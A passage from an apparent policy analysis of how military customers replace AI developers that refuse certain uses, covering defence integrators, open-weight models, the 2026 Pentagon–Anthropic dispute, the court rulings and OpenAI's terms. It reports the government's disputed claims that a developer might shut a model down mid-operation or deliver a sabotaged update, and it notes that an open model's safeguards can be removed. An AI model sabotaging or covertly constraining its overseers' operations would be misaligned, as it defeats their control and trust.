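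Even so, the White House was apparently prepared to let part of the NSA, its main signals-intelligence service, do without the best model, at least for a while. Harris and Cho write that the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on Mythos 5, the next version of Mythos, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. That same month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the agency's staff could no longer use it.

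Anthropic's lead in cyber work didn't win it any concessions elsewhere either. In November 2026 Michael still called the company a supply-chain risk. When asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and not for "those things that they refuse to do". The Pentagon treated Mythos as a separate issue from Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it had suppliers it considered good enough for most of its other work.

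A developer whose model nobody can match could try withholding it until the government accepts limits on uses that competitors would willingly support. It would have to reach a deal quickly, because it would lose this leverage as soon as a willing competitor's model was good enough for the same work.

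## Defence contractors that bring other firms' models into government

A competitor's model is of little use to a government that can't install it on government systems. The argument's fourth premise is that the government can reach a willing supplier in time and at a tolerable cost. Integrators, the contractors that build other firms' models into government systems, make this more likely because most of what they have built stays in place after a developer refuses.

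### What an integrator does

Suppose the interior ministry hires an integrator to build its surveillance tool. The integrator already has a contract with the ministry, staff with security clearances, and computers that the security authorities have approved. A developer with none of these can supply its model through the integrator. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) observed that companies that had mastered the government's complex contracting requirements had an advantage.

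The contractor then links the ministry's phone records, messages and case files, which may sit in separate databases, and sets which officials may see which records. None of this work depends on a particular language model.

The contractor connects another developer's model to its own software. When an analyst types a question, the software finds the relevant records, sends them to the model with the question and written instructions, and displays the answer. The analyst may not know whose model wrote it. If the developer later refuses the work, the contractor can send the same records and question to a different developer's model.

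Under a November 2024 partnership, Palantir added Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models to its AI Platform, which customers use to apply language models to their own data. The models ran on Amazon's cloud, in a Palantir environment already accredited for data up to Secret. Claude did not receive its own authorization for the most sensitive unclassified work until June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Palantir could therefore offer Claude for Secret work about seven months before that. A developer that wants to replace one that has refused can likewise use a contractor's existing accreditation instead of waiting for its own authorization.

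### Project Maven after Google

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to use software to pick out objects in drone footage. Google worked on it as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology firm. In June 2018, after the staff protests, Google told employees that it would not renew its contract when it ended in 2019.

Press reports in 2019 named Palantir and Anduril, a young weapons company, among the firms that had taken on Maven work. The Pentagon lost a very capable supplier when Google left, but it kept the programme, the footage and its other contractors. It is unclear how much time it lost.

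Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which does far more than label drone footage. Wei and Shu describe a shift in military AI from narrow image recognition to systems that combine data and support targeting and planning. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. NATO bought a version in 2025.

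TechSpot reports that the Pentagon got its classified access to Claude largely through Palantir's Maven platform. Google had abandoned Project Maven after its staff objected, and the project later became a main route by which the military used Anthropic's model.

### Anduril, Scale AI and Helsing

In December 2024 Anduril and OpenAI announced a partnership on defences against drones. Anduril makes sensors, interceptors and Lattice, the software that links them. OpenAI would contribute its models, and Anduril would contribute its data on drone threats. OpenAI's policy still banned developing weapons, and the companies presented the project as a way to protect troops from attack. But Lattice can connect many kinds of equipment, so whether OpenAI's models are used only for air defence depends partly on how Anduril builds the system.

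Scale AI, which became known for preparing training data for AI developers, went further and altered the model it supplies. In November 2024, as Meta opened Llama to US national-security work, Scale announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on military material. Scale offers it to government customers through its Donovan platform. Because Scale had Llama 3's parameters, it could adapt the model without waiting for Meta to build a military version. Scale became less independent of Meta in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of the company.

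Europe's best-known example is Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021 that makes strike drones and AI for military aircraft. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Mistral to develop models that can interpret images and language and choose actions for military equipment. Helsing also trains its own specialised AI, including a system that flew a Swedish Gripen fighter in 2025 tests. If Mistral withdrew, Helsing would lose help with general-purpose models but keep its flying software. Mistral seems unlikely to object, since its usage policy doesn't apply to models that run on a partner's own infrastructure.

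### What it still costs to change models

An integrator makes it cheaper to replace a model, but much of the work remains.

| Part of the system | What the integrator keeps in place | What a change of model still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The integrator's agreement with the agency | A licence or contract for the new model |
| Data | Connections and access permissions | Checks that the new model handles the same inputs |
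| Prompts | The software that sends them | Rewriting them to suit the new model |
| Testing | Test questions and earlier results | New tests of every important task |
| Accreditation | The approved computing environment | Approval of the new model |
| Staff | A familiar screen | Learning where the new model makes mistakes |

Prompts cause trouble because models respond differently to the same instructions. One model may return a two-line summary in the format the next program needs, while another writes a page or declines to answer. Wei and Shu recommend converting every model's output into a common format before it reaches other software. They also recommend keeping approval and escalation rules in software the state controls, so engineers don't have to rebuild them for each new model.

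According to the California court, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its behaviour with a baseline and with human answers. A replacement from another developer would need similar checks, which are hard to skip, and staff would have to unlearn some habits. Wei and Shu warn that operators gradually adapt their expectations to the model they use most.

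In an invented example, the ministry has ten applications, each built directly around one developer's product. Moving each application to another model takes seven weeks of engineering: four to reconnect the data, one to rewrite the prompts and two to test the result. Moving all ten takes 70 weeks. With an integrator, the data stays connected, so the total might fall to 30 weeks. If the ministry had already prepared and tested a second model, it would have done those 30 weeks of work before the refusal and could switch almost at once.

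By February 2026, the Pentagon had not done enough to prepare a spare model in case it lost Claude. A senior official told Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The official was threatening to drop Anthropic in the same interview, so had little reason to exaggerate its importance. Palantir's software could not make up for the lack of another model ready for classified work. Weeks later, the Pentagon nevertheless ordered Claude's removal from its systems, including Maven.

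### How a developer's limits pass through a contractor

When a government buys through an integrator, the developer may have no contract with the agency that uses its model. The developer then has to put its limits in its contract with the integrator and rely on that company to apply them. Anthropic did this by requiring the companies whose platforms carried Claude to agree to its policy for Pentagon work.

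An integrator can end up with conflicting contracts. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order covers any Pentagon contract "through which AI services are procured", which on its face includes contracts with integrators. The Pentagon had also asked Anthropic for a term that would let the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. If an integrator has promised the Pentagon any lawful use but has agreed with the developer to exclude two uses, it cannot honor both contracts when the Pentagon requests an excluded use that is lawful. The Pentagon's business is probably worth more to the integrator than its relationship with the developer, and the integrator can replace the developer's model.

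A developer's limits on how its model is used are also harder to interpret when the model is part of a larger system. For example, a model might summarise thousands of intelligence reports, a second program might rank the people they mention, and an officer might choose targets from the ranking. If the developer has banned the use of its model for targeting, the contractor could argue that the model only summarised documents. The developer would struggle to dispute this because it cannot see the rest of the system.

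The official who spoke to Axios said there was considerable grey area around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual cases. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its two bans. Anthropic would have learned about at least some contested uses if the Pentagon had to ask permission for each case, but few armed forces would agree to do so.

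Without that kind of arrangement, a developer depends on its contractor for information. The contractor may be unable to share classified details and has a commercial reason not to report its customer. A developer that suspects a breach can withhold newer models, end the contract or question the contractor, though in Anthropic's case the Pentagon treated a question as a threat.

### The reported use of Claude in Venezuela

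The dispute concerned the January 2026 US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the raid through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters relayed the story but could not immediately verify it (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two sources who said the military had used Claude during the raid as well as to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did, and it was unclear whether the use involved Palantir. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, but that doesn't show what it did in Venezuela. Anthropic declined to comment on whether anyone had used Claude in any specific operation.

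Accounts of what happened next conflict. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was used in the raid, in a way that suggested disapproval because people had been shot. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the Palantir executive also took the question as disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

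Michael later put part of the government's account on the record. In a March 2026 memo, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of its technology in "warfighting systems" even though its contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor clearly permitted that use. He explained in a court declaration that he was referring to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a vendor of software that supports operations. The court's description of his declaration does not name the vendor or the operation.

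The court could not tell from the government's record whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the morality or legality of the use, or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. Both sides agree that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it.

There is official testimony that an Anthropic executive commented on a military use of its technology. The claims that the military used Claude through Palantir in the Venezuela raid rest on unnamed sources. A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy. If Anthropic was confident of this, it must have relied on what others told it.

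Even asking a question can harm a developer in this position. Michael's memo listed the comment among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Other developers that sell through integrators may decide it is safer not to ask how the government uses their models.

### The contractor still needs a model

An integrator that can switch between models still needs a suitable model to use. Palantir has no frontier model of its own, so if every frontier developer refused, it would need to find an adequate open-weight model. Integrators can also refuse. Relying on one contractor for data connections makes it easier for a ministry to change model suppliers, but the contractor itself may be much harder to replace.

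Grogan argues that integrators are displacing the developers whose models they use. He may be right about work that many models can do, but not about work that still needs the best ones.

The Pentagon has turned to two American suppliers of open-weight models, Nvidia and Reflection AI. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's May 2026 agreement with the Pentagon centres on Nemotron, a family of models for agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Nvidia makes most of its money from the chips that run AI, so it benefits when more organisations run models themselves. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) cites a usage ranking of open models in which Nemotron placed highest among American models in October, though popularity with software developers is weak evidence of its value to an army.

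Defence contractors are already building on Nemotron. Palantir (2026) announced that L3Harris, a large US arms manufacturer, was using the models in its effort to own its AI, and that the two companies would explore models for field operations. Heidi Wood, an L3Harris executive, said that open-source models would let the company "retain critical rights to terms of use". She also claimed that L3Harris's own models had outperformed those of the frontier developers in internal tests and cut costs by 95%. The announcement is marketing and gives no details of the tests, but Wood's remark about terms of use shows that at least one contractor values open models partly because their developers have less say over how it uses them.

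Reflection signed its Pentagon agreement before it had released a model. It published the parameters of its first model, Beam, on 16 October 2026. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company also released its methods for the later stages of training, which could help a contractor adapt the model. Reflection followed with a safety report on 5 November. It has given only vetted organisations early access to Laser, a separate tool for testing cyber defences.

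Beam has 501 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they need about 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight data-centre chips. An integrator could run the model in a secure facility, but not on a soldier's laptop. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports more than 40 launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, both of which host classified data. Beam would still need approval for each classified system.

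The licence also affects whether a developer can refuse an integrator. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) compares Beam with Muse Spark Open, a larger model that Meta had released a day earlier. Reflection released Beam under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model for any purpose, so every integrator already has Reflection's permission. Under Meta's licence, a firm whose revenue exceeds $20 million must reach its own deal with Meta before it can offer the model as a paid service, and Meta could use that requirement to refuse some integrators.

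Beam performs worse than the leading open-weight models. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) lists scores of 80.1 for Beam, 81.0 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well models carry out tasks by typing computer commands. Reflection measured Beam's score itself. On a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, FutureSearch put Beam tenth among open-weight models. After Artificial Analysis rescaled the index, Beam scored about 17.7, against 30.6 for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and 46.5 for the Chinese leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

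Judging by these scores, Beam is a poor substitute for the best closed models in difficult cyber work, but it may be adequate for summarising reports or sorting messages. An integrator that runs it for those jobs has little to fear from a later refusal. Reflection acknowledges that users can remove the model's safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026). The company can still decline to publish a successor, and its safety framework allows it to withhold a model if release would create severe, irreversible risks.

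## How the Pentagon replaced Anthropic in 2026

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic tests all four premises. Anthropic refused, its competitors signed, and the Pentagon took about seven months to remove Anthropic's model from its systems. But OpenAI, the most prominent replacement, said it had kept much the same limits as Anthropic, so the case may not show a willing supplier defeating a refusal.

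### Two limits and one demand

The dispute began with a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff AI tools for unclassified work. When the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack people without a human decision.

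Between early December and early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes several of them. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. On surveillance, he wrote that AI makes things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

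A hypothetical case shows why a ban on unlawful surveillance would not have satisfied him. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy the location records of ten million phones, but its analysts can study only a few hundred people. A language model could write a profile of every phone's owner, and the purchase would still be lawful.

The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. If that is true, the two sides disagreed mainly about who would write the limits and who would interpret them in doubtful cases.

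### The ultimatum and the ban

On 23 February 2026, xAI agreed that the Pentagon could use its models on classified systems for any lawful purpose. When Hegseth met Amodei the next day, he already had a willing supplier. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but told the company to accept all lawful uses by 5:00 p.m. on 27 February. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel its services. These threats were hard to reconcile, since they treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

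Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

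The Pentagon had therefore signed one substitute three days before Anthropic's public refusal and another the day after it. But it kept negotiating with Anthropic, even after Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." This suggests that the Pentagon could not replace Claude at once, since it would then have had less reason to keep negotiating.

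The talks failed anyway. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. Google reached its own agreement for classified work in April, and on 1 May the Pentagon named the eight firms it had cleared for classified networks. By then it had several companies willing to do most of what Claude had been doing.

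### How long the replacement took

The table counts days from Amodei's public refusal on 26 February.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | xAI accepts any lawful use | −3 |
| 27 February | OpenAI announces its agreement | 1 |
| 1 May | The Pentagon names eight cleared firms | 64 |
| 8 June | Press report that the Pentagon is still testing replacements on classified systems | 102 |
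| 31 August | Grok and ChatGPT join GenAI.mil | 186 |
| 10 September | Michael estimates that 90% of the move is complete | 196 |
| 5 October | The Pentagon announces that it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 221 |

The date the Pentagon first had a working substitute is the hardest to establish. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on 8 June that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael saying on 10 September that all the work on Palantir's Maven platform had moved "months ago". If "months" means at least two, Maven had a working replacement by about 10 July, no more than four and a half months after the refusal.

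Michael did not say whether his figure of 90% referred to systems, users or tasks, so the remaining 10% could have been a few minor tools or the work that was hardest to move.

The Pentagon missed Hegseth's six-month deadline by more than five weeks. It told the BBC on 5 October that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, and gave no reason for the delay. That statement may be too broad, because in November Michael denied only that the Pentagon was using Claude for war activities and for the work that Anthropic refuses.

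Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. A contractor serving the Food and Drug Administration switched from Claude to a competitor's model. Blocking a chatbot takes far less work than replacing a model inside an intelligence system, so we can infer little from these removals about how soon the Pentagon could have finished.

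Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the long process of removing Anthropic's models showed that such models are "not just plug and play". Palantir's platform already held the data and the security approvals, but the Pentagon still needed months to test and install other models.

The Pentagon kept using Claude during those seven months while it prepared the replacements, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave it without AI. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition, and it could not switch off the copies of Claude already on Pentagon systems.

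The Pentagon could also have shortened the process by preparing a second model when it first made its demand. Michael later told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any developer might fall behind. The Pentagon now has several models installed, so it should need less time to replace the next developer that refuses.

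### Whether the replacements were good enough

Michael, who had led the negotiations against Anthropic, claimed that troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both". He gave no test results and may have been comparing new ChatGPT models with older versions of Claude.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made a similar claim on American television. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that he said models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, had replaced Claude without hampering operations. Palantir sells the Pentagon a platform that can switch between models, so he had a commercial reason to say that switching is painless.

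A former senior defence official told the BBC that there was "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" and other tools when Hegseth first gave the order. But two people familiar with the department's use of AI said that some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months.

One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents or connect the models to their email. Officials using Claude on GenAI.mil would have faced the same limits, so the time difference is not strong evidence that Claude was better.

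Nobody has published a comparison of the models on the Pentagon's own tasks, but the department finished the change while fighting a war, which suggests that the replacements were adequate for most of the work. Specialised cyber work was an exception, as the government's interest in Mythos showed.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, so the Pentagon began removing Claude as the fighting started. Several people told the BBC that in the last week of September the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in military operations against Iran. They described it as a critical tool for sorting through huge amounts of information.

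TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish account of the same BBC report, describes how analysts used Maven to examine satellite images and drone footage. The platform passed data to Claude and other large language models, which helped identify possible military targets and write one-page reports for senior officers.

These sources contradict Michael if analysts were using Claude through Maven, which he said had moved to other models months before. But Maven may have moved while analysts used Claude through other systems. The BBC's sources include former officials and contractors who worked closely with the Pentagon on AI, but several of them spoke anonymously. Michael spoke on the record, and Sankar supports him, but both had reasons to present the change as quick and easy. The Pentagon has said nothing about the missed deadline, so it is impossible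 to choose between these accounts with confidence.

Anthropic's two limits did not keep Claude out of the war, because they allowed it to help choose targets as long as people made the decision to attack. A US strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count. Sankar disputed a report that military staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI, and thought human error was more likely. Amodei said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike. A developer that permits nearly all military work and cannot see how the customer uses its model may never learn whether the model contributed to a strike.

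### Whether OpenAI agreed to what Anthropic refused

OpenAI says it did not agree to mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons. If so, its agreement is not a simple example of one willing firm defeating another's refusal. OpenAI revised the agreement in early March, after critics complained that the first version allowed too much surveillance, and has published parts of the wording. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated terms.

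| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI, as revised in March |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Lawful uses, apart from two bans and a few lesser restrictions | All lawful uses, within stated limits |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
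| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate ban | No automated decision where the rules require a person's approval |
| Where the model runs | On classified systems that Anthropic cannot see into | In the cloud only |

The revised wording on surveillance is close to Anthropic's and in one respect broader, because it isn't limited to "mass" surveillance. It also covers bought data, as in the example of the ten million phones. But it bans only intentional surveillance and ties the ban to existing law. A government lawyer could argue that a search aimed at foreigners was not intentional surveillance of Americans, even if it collected data on thousands of Americans.

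Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms differ more on weapons. Anthropic ruled out lethal autonomous warfare even where the law allowed it. OpenAI's clause applies only where a law or a Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without banning such weapons. OpenAI's principles of July 2026 also do not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon might, for example, want drones that search a fixed area for one hour and destroy any missile launcher they find. On a plain reading, Anthropic's ban would bar Claude from choosing which launchers to attack, while OpenAI's principles could let its model choose them once officers had made an informed decision about the area, the time and the type of target. The cloud-only term might still prevent this, because a drone can lose its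 connection.

Amodei did not believe OpenAI's limits were real. In an internal memo that *The Information* published, he called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of the messaging about it "straight up lies". He was not a neutral judge, since he wrote the memo on the day OpenAI took the agreement his company had lost. Other critics said only that outsiders cannot confirm the limits while the government keeps the contract's oversight section secret.

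If the limits are nearly the same, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had rejected from Anthropic. One explanation is that OpenAI's terms are weaker on the points that matter, because they mostly restate rules the Pentagon already follows and so leave it free to do anything lawful. Another is that the Pentagon found the limits acceptable but broke with Anthropic over its public criticism. Amodei's memo supports the second explanation, as one would expect, and so does the California ruling. The wording on weapons supports the first. Both could be true if the Pentagon accepted OpenAI because its limits were weaker and was too irritated with Anthropic to accept it.

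For the argument about willing suppliers, it helps to treat each use separately:

- Ordinary military work, such as analysing intelligence, was never what Anthropic refused. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from it and found other suppliers.
- Mass surveillance of Americans is a use that OpenAI also refuses, by its own account. The willing supplier is xAI, which accepts whatever the Pentagon considers lawful, so two refusals would still not amount to denial.
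- Autonomous weapons may have two willing suppliers, since xAI accepts any lawful use and OpenAI's terms seem to permit some weapons that Anthropic's would exclude.

No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used any company's model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons since the break. Anthropic's competitors demonstrably gave the Pentagon a replacement for Claude's other uses and the freedom to decide for itself, within the law, how to use their models. No public test has shown whether xAI's model would be good enough for the uses Anthropic refused. It might sort messages well enough but control weapons badly.

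### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected officials, Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier should not add its own rules. A company that sells helicopters doesn't choose which lawful raids they fly on. Limits on things like "mass surveillance" are not always clear, and in a doubtful case an officer might have to abandon a lawful operation or wait for a company's lawyers. Michael's claim that Anthropic expected the Pentagon to call for an exception is an example of this concern.

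Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a court brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty was greatest before May, when the Pentagon had almost no alternative to Claude on its classified networks.

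This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. It is a weaker reason to punish Anthropic, which did not try to stop any operation and, Amodei wrote, had never objected to a particular one. The helicopter comparison also has limits, because a manufacturer that knows its helicopter can't fly safely in a storm should say so and may refuse to sell it for that purpose.

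Anthropic based its ban on autonomous warfare on the model's unreliability. The company had trained and tested the model and thought it would make mistakes that killed people. The Pentagon could answer that it tests weapons thoroughly before using them and that nobody was proposing to skip those tests. Anthropic's argument would also stop holding once the model became reliable enough, so the company would eventually have to drop the ban or give another reason for it.

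Anthropic's argument about surveillance would still apply if models improved, since a more capable model makes mass surveillance easier. Even if Congress should close any gaps in the law, as the usual reply holds, it may take years to do so, and until then a developer has to decide whether to sell a product for a use it believes will violate people's rights. Anthropic was asking to stay out of that use, which was a smaller request than forbidding it, as long as the Pentagon had other suppliers.

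Anthropic's third complaint was retaliation. A company that refuses a contract term normally loses the contract. Anthropic also faced an order that barred every military contractor from doing any business with it. If a government can do that, other developers have a reason to accept terms they would otherwise refuse, so there are more willing suppliers.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California heard the challenge to the presidential order, Hegseth's order to contractors and a designation under section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

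On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, but allowed the Pentagon to move to other AI providers by lawful means. On 8 April, however, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces their order. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

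Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, six months after the ban. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by denying it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the section 3252 designation was unlawful. That statute deals with the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and the government had shown no reason to think Anthropic would do so.

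The timing of the government's evidence greatly weakened its case. On 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation, Michael wrote the four-page memo that justified it. In his first court declaration, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it didn't have the access to do this, the government argued instead that the company might deliver a sabotaged update. Michael's friendly email of 4 March made the supposed danger even harder to believe. However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for five agencies, including NASA, on one statutory claim because they had taken no final action, though Anthropic still won its constitutional claims against them.

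On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under FASCSA, in a 2–1 decision written by Katsas. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person", with or without hostile intent, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not alter the model after delivery. It found that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the statute requires, but considered the error harmless because following them would not have changed the decision.

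Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "manipulate" broadly and neutrally, as something close to running or controlling, so a supplier's conduct can make it a risk whatever its motives. Every developer decides how its model responds to requests. If the majority is right, a company that openly trains its model to decline some military requests could face the same designation as a saboteur.

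The two rulings don't conflict on the statutes, because Congress defined the risk differently in each statute. They are harder to reconcile on the facts, since both courts were judging what the same officials did in the same week. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that the FASCSA order had nothing to do with the company's advocacy and followed from its refusal of a contract term.

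Under FASCSA, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* notes that Lin's ruling against the broader restrictions remains in place, so Hegseth cannot bar contractors from unrelated business with the company. Contractors do not have to remove Claude from their defence work until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

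Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. It warned that US companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

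In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. No decision on the rehearing request had appeared by 3 December 2026.

If Anthropic won every remaining appeal, that would lift a penalty for refusing, but the Pentagon could still use OpenAI, Google and xAI. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and the D.C. Circuit's ruling also leaves it free to buy elsewhere.

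## Microsoft's 2025 withdrawal from an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025, an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly moved a huge archive of recorded phone calls out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands within days, weeks before Microsoft cut off the service. By comparison, the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. Microsoft withheld mainly storage and speech processing, which several other cloud companies also sell.

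### What Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's cloud

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals-intelligence agency, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published a joint investigation into the unit's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. It traces the unit's use of Azure to a late-2021 meeting between its commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft says that Nadella attended for only ten minutes and that the company did not know about any surveillance of civilians.

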